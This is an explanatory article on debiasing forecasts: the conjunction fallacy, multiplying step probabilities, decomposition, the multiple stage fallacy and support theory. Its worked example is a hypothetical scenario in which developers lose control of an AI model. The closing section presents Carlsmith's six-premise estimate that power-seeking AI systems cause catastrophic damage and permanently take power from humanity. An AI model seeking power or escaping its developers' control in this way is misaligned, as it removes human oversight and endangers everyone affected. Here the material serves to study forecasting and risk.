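# Debiasing readers of detailed forecasts: step-by-step probabilities, frequency formats, premortems and structured critique

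## Why does a detailed story about the future seem more likely than it is?

Debiasing is the attempt to reduce a systematic error in human judgment by training people, changing the question they answer or giving them a procedure to follow. One such error, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, is plausibility bias, the tendency to rate a scenario as more probable because its details make a convincing story. Each detail in a forecast is one more thing that has to come true, so adding details can only lower the probability of the whole forecast, but readers often have the opposite impression. A bare prediction of a serious AI accident may seem vague and doubtful, while a version with a date, a culprit and a chain of causes seems like something that could happen.

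The error matters most where people have little besides stories to rely on. Military planners write scenarios about wars that have never happened, and writers on AI write them about machines that nobody has built. *AI 2027*, for example, is a long narrative from 2025 that follows the development of advanced AI over several years. Proposed remedies range from simple arithmetic to appointing an official critic. Judging them requires a fairly precise account of the error and of what would count as correcting it.

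### The conjunction rule and the conjunction fallacy

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that A and B both happen is never higher than the probability of either event: P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B). This is because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens, and there may be other cases in which A happens without B. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, illustrate the rule with playing cards. Drawing a red queen is less likely than drawing a red card, and less likely than drawing a queen. The rule holds whether or not A and B are related, even if B would make A certain.

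People accept in the abstract that a combination of events can't be more probable than one of its parts, but they break this rule in particular cases. The best-known demonstration is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983). They described an invented woman named Linda, a 31-year-old former philosophy student who was single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. 85% of the students chose the second answer, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

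The students broke no rule if they took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", so Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to rule out that reading. When they changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, 57% of a new group still rated the combination higher. When they offered a hypothetical $10 bet instead of asking about probability, 56% bet on the combination. Training helped, but 36% of a group of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

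Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect, but its size depends heavily on the procedure. In *The Conjunction Effect*, Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and colleagues (2003) found it with combinations of three statements as well as two, and found no sign that paying for correct answers reduced it. About 57% of students made the error when they rated the combination first, compared with 31% when they rated its parts first. In a *Meta-Psychology* replication with 1,032 participants and frequency questions, Chandrashekar and colleagues found the effect for Linda but not for James, a second invented character.

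Besides the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked people about future events. In April 1982, 245 undergraduates estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Half judged the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the probability of a California earthquake causing a flood with the same toll. California is in North America, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

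Professional forecasters also rated a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, one group of analysts put the chance of a complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations during 1983 at 0.14% on average. A second group, asked about a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break, put it at 0.47%. In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out that the wording can't explain this result, because each group saw only one statement and so nobody could have taken "a break" to mean "a break without an invasion". He also suggests that readers count how many details their favorite futurist attaches to each prediction.

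A limitation of using separate groups is that no individual forecaster contradicted himself, so the error shows up only when the groups' answers are compared. Tversky and Kahneman also say that they built their questions to elicit errors. Their percentages therefore show that the mistake is easy to provoke, but not how often it occurs when people read ordinary forecasts.

### Why detail persuades

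Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this mistake because they replace a hard question about probability with an easier one. For Linda, the easier question is how well a description fits her, and "feminist bank teller" fits better than "bank teller". For events, it is often how strongly a cause would bring about an effect. A reader who sees the earthquake and the flood together naturally thinks about how likely a flood would be *given* an earthquake. This conditional probability can be high even when earthquakes of that size are rare, and it raises the reader's estimate that both will happen.

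One of their experiments isolated the effect of a causal link. They asked students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second option. When they changed that option to say that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55, the error rate fell to 29%. The probabilities of having had a heart attack and of being over 55 were the same as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

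In their experience, adding a cause or motive raised the judged probability of an act most when the addition explained the act reasonably well, seemed fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. Careful scenario writers aim for these same qualities, so readers who treat careful writing as a sign of a probable forecast may be misled.

Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes another possible cause, a kind of averaging in which a plausible claim makes up for an implausible one beside it. Averaging probably explains some errors but cannot explain all of them, because an average lies between its parts, and Tversky and Kahneman found students who ranked a combination above *both* of its parts. *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy* (Trpin and Hartmann) discusses the view that people are correctly judging something other than probability, such as how well the statements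 fit together. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, 2022) goes further and argues that where nobody can assign probabilities, people adopt a narrative that feels right and use it to imagine what comes next. On any of these accounts, readers find a forecast more likely partly because it is a good story, and a long story may also absorb them enough that they raise fewer objections.

### The full story and the main outcome

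A single invented scenario will serve as an example throughout. It has four steps:

- (A) A lab automates most of its AI research by 2029.
- (B) A rival steals the model.
- (C) The government orders the race to continue.
- (D) The developers lose control of the model.

The full story is all four steps happening as told. The main outcome is the event the scenario is chiefly about, here D, however it happens. Developers could lose control of a model even if nobody had stolen it, no government had given any orders, or humans had still done most of the research. The main outcome includes all of these paths as well as the full story, so it must be at least as probable as the full story and may be many times more probable.

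A reader can overrate the full story and underrate the main outcome at the same time. Tversky and Kahneman warned that using scenarios to assess probabilities favors an outcome that arises from a chain of likely-looking steps over an equally probable outcome that can arise in many ways, each of them unlikely. The chain is easier to picture than the many alternatives, which few readers will list.

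Readers can also be too skeptical of a detailed story. Someone who finds step C absurd may dismiss the whole scenario, including D, even though D does not depend on C. They may then badly underestimate the danger, even if they are right that the full story is unlikely. Techniques that make people doubt the steps, including multiplying the steps' probabilities, have to avoid causing this mistake.

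### Four things that debiasing could improve

Probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability, and accurate if they are close to what happens. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) illustrate the difference with London weather in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. A 10% chance of rain in London in December is a misleading estimate, even if it is consistent with the forecaster's other beliefs. Rating "rain and snow" as more probable than "rain" is incoherent regardless of the weather.

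Confidence is how high a probability someone gives, or how sure they say they are. Lowering it is an improvement only if it was too high. Calibration is the match between someone's stated confidence and how often they are right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen.

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster can be well calibrated but less accurate than someone who is poorly calibrated. Suppose that two out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which two to expect, and her score is 0.16. Another forecaster gave 70% to the two that happened and 10% to the other eight. His calibration is poor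 because his probabilities were too far from 100% and 0%, but his score is 0.026.

Imagine a reader of the four-step scenario who gives the full story 30% and the main outcome 20%, which breaks the conjunction rule. After a warning about detailed stories, she lowers them to 5% and 10%. Her answers are now coherent and her confidence is lower, so the warning worked on two of the four measures. Whether it helped her accuracy depends on what happens. If the developers lose control of the model without any theft, her Brier score over the two questions worsens from 0.365 to about 0.41. If they never lose control, it improves from 0.065 to about 0.006. A single scenario therefore can't settle whether such warnings help in general, and two answers are too few to judge her calibration.

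Beliefs that follow the rules of probability can be less accurate than beliefs that break them. *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and allows a 1% chance that it does. This belief is coherent, because the probabilities add up to 100%, but it is disastrous. Someone who puts the chance that HIV causes AIDS at 99.9% and the chance that it doesn't at 1% is incoherent, because the total is 100.9%, but is far closer to the truth.

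Coherence and accuracy are still related. Perfectly accurate probabilities would also be coherent. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* that for any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set would score better however things turned out. The proof needs some reasonable assumptions about the scoring, and it does not guarantee that a person trying to be consistent will find the better set. Evidence of the link in people's judgments was weak for a long time. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, a survey of economists, consistent respondents were no more accurate than the others. Zhu and colleagues then asked poker novices, amateurs and experts how often certain three-card combinations turn up. In all three groups, more coherent people tended to be more accurate, even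 when coherence and accuracy were measured on different questions.

AI forecasters show a similar pattern. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) compares 15 models on forecasts about stocks, and the ranking by coherence closely matches the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But this doesn't show that making a given forecaster more coherent will make it more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested that on an AI system's forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, and the results depended on the method. One method removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score about 4% worse. A standard recalibration method increased the contradictions and also worsened the score slightly. A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast cut contradictions by more than 80% and improved the score by about 9%.

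### Readers, forecasters, planners and groups

Researchers can check coherence and confidence on the day of an experiment, but they can't check calibration and accuracy until the outcomes are known. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field of advanced AI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

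They also advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, without arguing over precise probabilities. A defense ministry prepares for a war over Taiwan even if it thinks the war is unlikely, because the damage would be great. Dwelling on an improbable story can therefore be sensible for a planner. Planners can also change their plan when they find a weak step in it. Forecasters choose their own numbers and can look for more evidence, and members of a group can argue with each other.

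A reader of a finished scenario can do less, because someone else has chosen the steps and the reader may never be asked for a probability. The reader is like the students who saw the earthquake and the flood together and never saw the flood alone. Tversky and Kahneman thought that tests like this, in which each group sees only one version, may reflect everyday reasoning more realistically. In such tests, people with advanced statistical training ranked the statements about Linda much as beginners did. Their training helped only when they saw the two statements side by side and the comparison was plain. Most debiasing experiments have tested forecasters, planners or groups, so their results apply to solitary readers only by inference.

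## Does multiplying the probabilities of the steps improve a forecast?

A reader of a finished scenario can estimate how likely each step is and multiply the estimates, which is probably the simplest remedy for plausibility bias. This is a form of decomposition, which means splitting a forecast into parts, judging each part and combining the answers by a rule. The multiplication removes some inconsistencies by arithmetic alone. It is much less certain that it also makes forecasts more accurate, and researchers have rarely tested it on chains of future events.

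### The chain rule

For a story with four steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A, B) × P(D given A, B, C)

Every factor after P(A) is a conditional probability, so it assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that a reader of the four-step AI scenario makes these estimates:

- There is a 50% chance that a lab automates most of its AI research by 2029 (A).
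- If that happens, there is a 40% chance that a rival steals the model (B).
- If both happen, there is a 50% chance that the government orders the race to continue (C).
- If all three happen, there is a 30% chance that the developers lose control of the model (D).

The first two steps together have a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4), the first three have a 10% chance, and the full story has a 3% chance. The 3% figure may surprise her, because none of her estimates was below 30%. It applies only to the full story, so she has to estimate the probability of the main outcome separately.

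A common mistake is to estimate the chance of each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The same reader might put the overall chance of a theft at only 25%, because rivals have less reason to steal from a lab that has not automated its research. She might put the overall chance of the government order at 20%, and of losing control at 15%. Multiplying 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15 gives about 0.4%, an eighth of the correct answer. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the second ignores that each step makes the next more likely.

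The same mistake can make the answer too high. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, illustrate the rule with the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of 52 cards. The chance of an ace on the first draw is 4/52. If it is an ace, three aces remain among 51 cards, so the chance of drawing two is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.45%. Using 4/52 for both draws gives 0.59%. Similarly, one step in a forecast can make a later one less likely. For example, a theft might frighten developers into controlling their models more strictly, which would reduce the chance of a later loss of control.

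Correct multiplication stops a reader from rating the full story as more likely than its opening steps, because multiplying a probability by a number no greater than 1 can't raise it. It doesn't rule out every conjunction fallacy. If her steps multiplied to more than 2%, but she also believed that the chance of losing control by any path was 2%, she would be rating the full story as more likely than one of its parts. She would notice only if she compared the two figures.

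### Why people seldom multiply without help

People who know the probabilities of the parts often average them, or combine them in another way that resembles adding. In the four-step scenario the average is 42.5%, about 14 times the correct answer. Averaging can also make a story seem more likely when detail is added. If the writer adds a fifth step that the reader thinks is 90% likely once the others have happened, the correct probability of the full story falls from 3% to 2.7%, but the average rises to 52%.

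In *Is there something special with probabilities?*, Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) tested this with an imaginary whisky production line with four independent steps. Some students saw the chance that each step would go right and judged the chance that the product would have no errors. If the steps have chances of 95%, 98%, 100% and 99%, the correct answer is their product, about 92%, while their average is 98%. Other students saw the chance of an error at each step and judged the chance of at least one error. Half of the 40 students worked on a mathematically identical problem about substances in the blood, which let the researchers check whether people treat probabilities differently from other numbers.

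Before training, the students made the errors that averaging would produce. They overestimated the chance that everything would go right and underestimated the chance that something would go wrong. An additive formula fitted the answers of 78% of the students better than a multiplicative one did. The students then practiced on 60 problems and saw the correct answer after each. After this practice, the additive formula fitted best for 42% of the students, and the typical error fell from about 23 percentage points to 9.

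Much of this improvement came from better shortcuts. Students who judged the chance of at least one error learned to add up the risks and report somewhat less than the total. Adding works well for small risks. For example, 5%, 2%, 0% and 1% add up to 8%, and the correct answer is 7.8%. Adding fails for the AI scenario, where the chances of failure at the four steps (50%, 60%, 50% and 70%) add up to 230%. The researchers saw signs of real multiplication only among students who judged the chance that the whisky would be free of errors. A second experiment included easier problems with only one or two risky steps, and the multiplicative formula again did better after practice when students judged the chance of no errors.

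In a more exact account of the error, people average the two probabilities but give most of the weight to the lower one. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave it a weight of 0.8. For two independent events with chances of 50% and 80%, the formula gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%, while the correct answer is 40%. People who judge this way commit the conjunction fallacy, because 56% is higher than the 50% chance of the less likely event alone.

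They tested whether knowing more about the parts would help. In the first experiment, 29 students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from one box or from two. After a second round of draws, their estimates for single boxes were closer to the truth, and they were better at ranking the combinations by likelihood. But they still overestimated the combinations by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 18 before, and in both rounds about half of their answers broke the conjunction rule.

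A memory aid had a larger effect in a second experiment with 41 students. The computer showed about half of them their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the combinations. These students overestimated the combinations by 8 points on average, compared with 20 for students without the aid. Fewer of their answers broke the conjunction rule (41% versus 58%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

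The aid worked better for some students than for others. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students who had it broke the rule in fewer than 10% of their answers, and 6 broke it in more than 90%. Seeing the numbers was not enough for some students, who would have needed a calculator or an instruction to multiply.

The researchers knew how many marbles of each kind were in the boxes, so they could measure accuracy as well as coherence. Their task was also easier than judging a scenario, because the events were independent and the students' estimates of the parts were already fairly good.

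### Are the parts easier to judge than the whole?

The case for breaking a forecast into steps and multiplying their probabilities assumes that people judge the steps well and go wrong mainly when they combine them. Multiplying can't correct poor estimates of the steps. In their 2009 review, Wright and colleagues found that experts judge probabilities best when they have plenty of relevant data and regular feedback, as weather forecasters do. Someone estimating the chance that a government responds in a particular way to the theft of an AI model has little of either. Wright and colleagues add that combining biased estimates magnifies the bias.

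The evidence on probabilities that most favors decomposition comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996). The researchers gave graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions and compared direct probability estimates with estimates built from parts. For the latter, a student judged how likely an answer was if a related statement was true and how likely it was if the statement was false, and a formula combined the judgments. The built estimates were more accurate, and more consistent when students answered the questionnaire again.

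That formula is different from the chain rule. Applied to the AI scenario, it would be:

P(D) = P(B) × P(D given B) + P(not B) × P(D given not B)

Suppose there is a 25% chance of a theft, a 30% chance that developers lose control if there is one, and a 10% chance that they lose control if there isn't. The overall chance that they lose control, with or without a theft, is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 15%. This is a weighted average of 30% and 10%, so it has to lie between them.

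Kleinmuntz and his coauthors attribute the improvement to the combining step, which reduced random errors and made overly extreme answers less common. Multiplying a long chain of probabilities instead tends to push the answer toward zero and let random errors build up. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general formula for how the random error in a combined estimate depends on its parts. Suppose four estimates of similar size are each typically off by 20%, independently of one another. Their average is typically off by about 10%, but their product is off by about 40%. The success with general knowledge questions is therefore weak evidence for multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a story.

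Errors in the same direction distort the product more than random ones. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that if two estimates are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. In the AI scenario, raising all four estimates by 20% would turn 3% into about 6.2%, and lowering them all by 20% would turn it into about 1.2%. Such errors are likely if a reader's general attitude to AI, or her liking for the story, affects her estimate of every step.

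MacGregor and Armstrong tested decomposition on quantities instead of probabilities. They asked 280 people about ten numbers, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. One group estimated each number directly, and the other made smaller estimates that could be multiplied together. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and decomposed estimates by a factor of less than 2.

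Decomposition improved the answers to five of the six questions about large, unfamiliar numbers but worsened the answers to three of the other four questions. Direct estimates of annual immigration from Argentina were typically wrong by a factor of about 5, and decomposed estimates by a factor of about 47. People disagreed about each part of that problem as much as about the total, and their errors were not independent.

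MacGregor and Armstrong recommend decomposition for very uncertain quantities if the parts are easier to estimate and their errors don't all run in the same direction. The probability of an unprecedented AI scenario is very uncertain, but the probability of each step may be no easier to estimate. They also expected people to misjudge very small numbers, which might be a reason to decompose long stories with tiny probabilities. But every extreme number in their experiment was large, so they did not test this expectation.

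Other research on decomposition has examined different kinds of estimates. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) studied how decomposition affects probability distributions, in which a person spreads probability over the possible values of an unknown quantity. Some evidence in favor of decomposition comes from time series, where forecasters estimate a trend and a seasonal pattern separately. Neither task involves predicting whether a chain of events will happen.

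### Tests on future events

*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) reports the experiment closest to the problem of AI scenarios. Thirty-six people forecast real events over a short period, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar in the next two months. They also forecast compound events, including two things both happening. The researchers then used each person's estimates for the parts to calculate what the probabilities of the compound events should have been.

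The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the ones people had made directly, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. People whose probabilities were more coherent were not noticeably better calibrated either.

This is evidence against relying on multiplication for accuracy, but it comes from one small group of untrained forecasters. They had also judged compound events about as well as single ones, so there was little error for multiplication to correct. Multiplication might help more with questions like Tversky and Kahneman's, where people badly overestimate the probability of a combination of events.

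In the 2009 review, Wright and colleagues offer another explanation: the researchers may have split the problems in ways that did not match how the forecasters thought about them. They suggest letting people divide the problems themselves. A reader of a published scenario usually starts with the writer's parts, although she can replace them.

The review found little evidence on whether decomposition makes probabilities more valid, as opposed to more coherent. For events in the far future, which nobody can check yet, it recommends making sure that the probabilities are at least coherent. By that standard, multiplying is worthwhile for an AI scenario, but a precise-looking 3% doesn't show that the reader has forecast well.

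Extra effort may explain some of the successes of decomposition. Someone who splits a question into parts usually spends longer on it, and may remember or look up more facts. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, the decomposition group answered half as many questions as the direct group because time was limited. A better test of multiplication would give two groups the same 20 minutes for each forecast and tell only one to multiply. Effort can't explain all the results, though, because some decomposed answers were worse. Long lists of unfamiliar conditional probabilities can also tire people and make them careless.

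Forecasting tournaments have not settled whether multiplying the probabilities of the steps improves a forecast. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers made more than a million forecasts of world events in tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. The project taught some of its forecasters to break questions into parts, but only as one of several techniques, so any advantage they had doesn't show how much this technique contributed.

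### Language models that forecast

Researchers can give a language model the same question many times with different instructions, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of a technique. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested four models on 100 yes-or-no questions about events settled in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. In the control condition, the researchers asked only for a probability, and they compared this with 37 other prompts, most of which added an instruction.

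One instruction was to identify the key events that contribute to the outcome, estimate the probability of each and combine them. This made the Brier score worse by 0.007, compared with average scores a little above 0.2. Dividing the time before the deadline into periods improved the score by 0.008, and a more general instruction to estimate the main components made it worse by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant. The key-events instruction moved the models' forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of about 17 percentage points compared with 13 in the control condition, without making them more accurate.

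Two instructions that involved conditional reasoning clearly made forecasts worse. Telling the models to start with a prior probability and update it with each new piece of information worsened the Brier score by 0.030. In a second study with six models, a prompt written by experienced human forecasters worsened the score by 0.023. The models had to give the odds of an event if each of two or three related statements were true, and then make a final judgment.

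When the researchers told the models only to reason step by step, the score improved by 0.011, which was again not statistically significant in their main analysis. Splitting a question into events did no better than this general instruction. The models both estimated the parts and combined them, so the experiment can't distinguish errors in the estimates from errors in combining them.

A stricter procedure had better results. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a system in which a language model searches for information but has to calculate its final probability by formula. The language model starts with a base probability, taken from a statistical model where a suitable one exists. For a question about a share price, the statistical model could be a standard model of how prices move. The language model then looks for relevant facts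 that the base probability leaves out, and gives each one a number by which to multiply the odds.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a base probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. If one fact multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another by 0.8, the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.3, or a probability of about 23%. The model has to merge or drop facts that share a cause, since counting them separately would exaggerate their effect.

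Cao and colleagues compared this structured system with a version of the same model that searched the web, weighed the evidence in prose and then chose a probability. They tested both with GPT-5.4 on 831 questions settled in April and May 2026. The structured system had better (lower) Brier scores on all three sources of questions. It scored 0.1225 versus 0.1342 on questions from Polymarket and 0.0870 versus 0.1028 on questions from Kalshi, both prediction markets, and 0.0922 versus 0.1274 on FutureX, a set of forecasting questions for AI systems. It also beat the probabilities implied by prices on both markets. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, the improvement on FutureX almost disappeared.

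AuditForecast shows that a formula can improve on a narrative judgment, but its formula adjusts the odds of a single event instead of applying the chain rule to a series of steps. Each new fact can raise or lower those odds, while each new step in a story can only make the full story less likely. The structure also changed what the model searched for and gave it calculations to run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of combining numbers with a formula. But Cao and colleagues found that the system scored worse when it used only the base probability, which suggests that the adjustments were useful.

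The size of the improvement varied with the subject. On Polymarket, GPT-5.4's score for questions about cryptocurrencies improved from 0.160 to 0.126, while its score for sports barely changed, from 0.254 to 0.252. Forecasters can calculate a base probability for prices from long records. Nobody has a comparable record of stolen AI models or of developers losing control of them, so a forecaster using this method on the four-step scenario would have to start from a guess.

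## When does multiplying steps give too low an answer?

Yudkowsky, who warned readers about burdensome details, also warns in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost any event look improbable by listing several stages that seem necessary for it, giving each one a moderate probability, and multiplying. He first called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because people who do it often say they are avoiding the conjunction fallacy.

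His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the chance implied by prediction markets was 74%.

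Trump won the nomination, but that one result doesn't show that 2% was too low, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable. His complaint is about the last two stages, which looked far easier once Trump had passed the others. The comparison with the markets is slightly unfair to Silver, because bettors in March also knew how many delegates each candidate had and who had dropped out.

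Small differences between estimates compound. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, five at 80% give 33%, and five at 70% give 17%. A reader who gives each step 70% when the right answer is 90% ends up with less than a third of the correct final figure. Yudkowsky blames three habits for low answers: treating steps as required when the outcome could happen without them, failing to raise the probabilities of later steps after imagining that the earlier ones happened, and avoiding probabilities near 0 or 1.

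### Steps that are not required

The full story in the four-step AI scenario had a 3% chance. Suppose another reader accepts the same estimates for the steps but also wants to know how likely the main outcome is, in which developers lose control of the model. She imagines 1,000 equally likely futures and sorts them by how far they follow the story.

| What happens | Futures | Futures in which developers lose control |
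|---|---|---|
| A lab automates its research, a rival steals the model and the government orders the race to continue (A, B and C) | 100 | 30 |
| A lab automates its research and a rival steals the model, but the government gives no such order (A and B, not C) | 100 | 15 |
| A lab automates its research, but nobody steals the model (A, not B) | 300 | 60 |
| No lab automates most of its research by 2029 (not A) | 500 | 5 |
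| Total | 1,000 | 110 |

The main outcome has an 11% chance, almost four times that of the full story. The largest group of bad futures, 60 of the 110, involves no theft. A reader who multiplied only the steps in the story would never have considered those 60.

Missing paths matter less when the outcome can't happen without the listed steps. Nobody could win the Republican nomination without collecting delegates, for example, and Yudkowsky doesn't think missing paths did much harm to Silver's forecast. Steps that a writer adds to make a story vivid, such as the theft, are much less likely to be necessary.

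### Conditional probabilities that stay too low

Even someone who remembers to assume that the earlier steps happened may not raise the probabilities of the later steps enough. Yudkowsky suspects that people update much less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen. A forecaster in 2015 could suppose that Trump had won the early states and still think of him as a weak candidate.

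A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a story has four steps, each of which depends on how careless governments and AI companies are, and they are equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, each step has a 90% chance. If they are careful, each step has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four chances together gives about 6%.

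The correct answer is the average over the two cases, (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2, or about 33%. The chain rule gives the same figure if the reader conditions each step on the earlier ones. The first step happening is strong evidence of carelessness, so it raises the chance of the second to 82%. The third then has an 89% chance and the fourth a 90% chance, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.9 is about 33%. A reader who understood this but raised each later figure only halfway from 50% to its correct value would get 16%, about half the correct answer.

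Even when a story's steps have no common cause like this, they usually come from one writer with one view of the world. If the first two or three come true in order, that is some evidence that the writer understood the situation, so a reader should consider the remaining steps more likely.

### Reluctance to give numbers near 0 or 1

People tend to give moderate probabilities, and an answer such as 98% can sound arrogant. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and someone splits it into ten steps, which must then average about 99% each. A reader who never goes above 95% for any step will get at most 60%, and the limit is lower still with 20 steps. A skeptic who wants a small number therefore has a reason to keep adding steps.

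Learning about bias can make this worse. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is greatest for people who have read a lot about overconfidence, because they have learned to distrust their own high probability estimates. The encyclopedia-style entry *multiple stage fallacy* says these arguments may also be more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy. If so, teaching people that detailed stories are improbable could make them easier to persuade with a long list of doubtful-looking steps.

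### Naming more paths can raise the total

Splitting a forecast can also push it up. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and his fellow psychologist Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

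P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

To unpack a description is to replace it with a list of its parts. If A consists of A1 and A2, which can't both happen, the theory says:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Naming the different ways an event could happen can make people judge it more likely, because it reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked. Having them judge each way separately can raise the total further. In one study, students gave an average estimate of 58% for the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%.

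In the AI scenario, suppose "developers lose control" has a support of 2 for some reader and "developers keep control" has a support of 8. She gives losing control a 20% chance. If a writer then lists a theft, a careless government and a technical mistake as ways to lose control, and the list doubles that support to 4, her answer rises to 4/12, or 33%. Listing ways to *keep* control would lower her answer.

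*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* raises the same concern about arguments that add up many alternative paths. Reluctance to give extreme numbers lowers a product but raises a sum, because every unlikely path gets a few percent, which may be too much. The table of 1,000 futures can contain this error too. If the reader were unwilling to put the risk below 5% in the futures where no lab automates its research, she would count 25 bad futures there instead of 5, and the total would rise from 11% to 13%. With a dozen such branches, the error could be serious.

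A forecast can come out too low or too high depending on which outcome is split into a long chain of steps and which into a list of alternatives. Neither effect shows what the right answer is. Support theory describes how judgments change with the description, and the estimate people give after seeing the alternatives listed is sometimes better because the list includes possibilities they had forgotten.

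### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument about multiplied steps in AI forecasting concerns *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

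| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
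| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to about 5% and stressed how unstable it was. His central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

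Carlsmith discussed the main objections to his method in the original report. He warned that he might not have adjusted his probabilities enough when assuming the earlier premises were true, that adding premises might lower the result because people avoid very high probabilities, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise was false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore called the product a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

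He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But this was not an independent check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep all his figures consistent.

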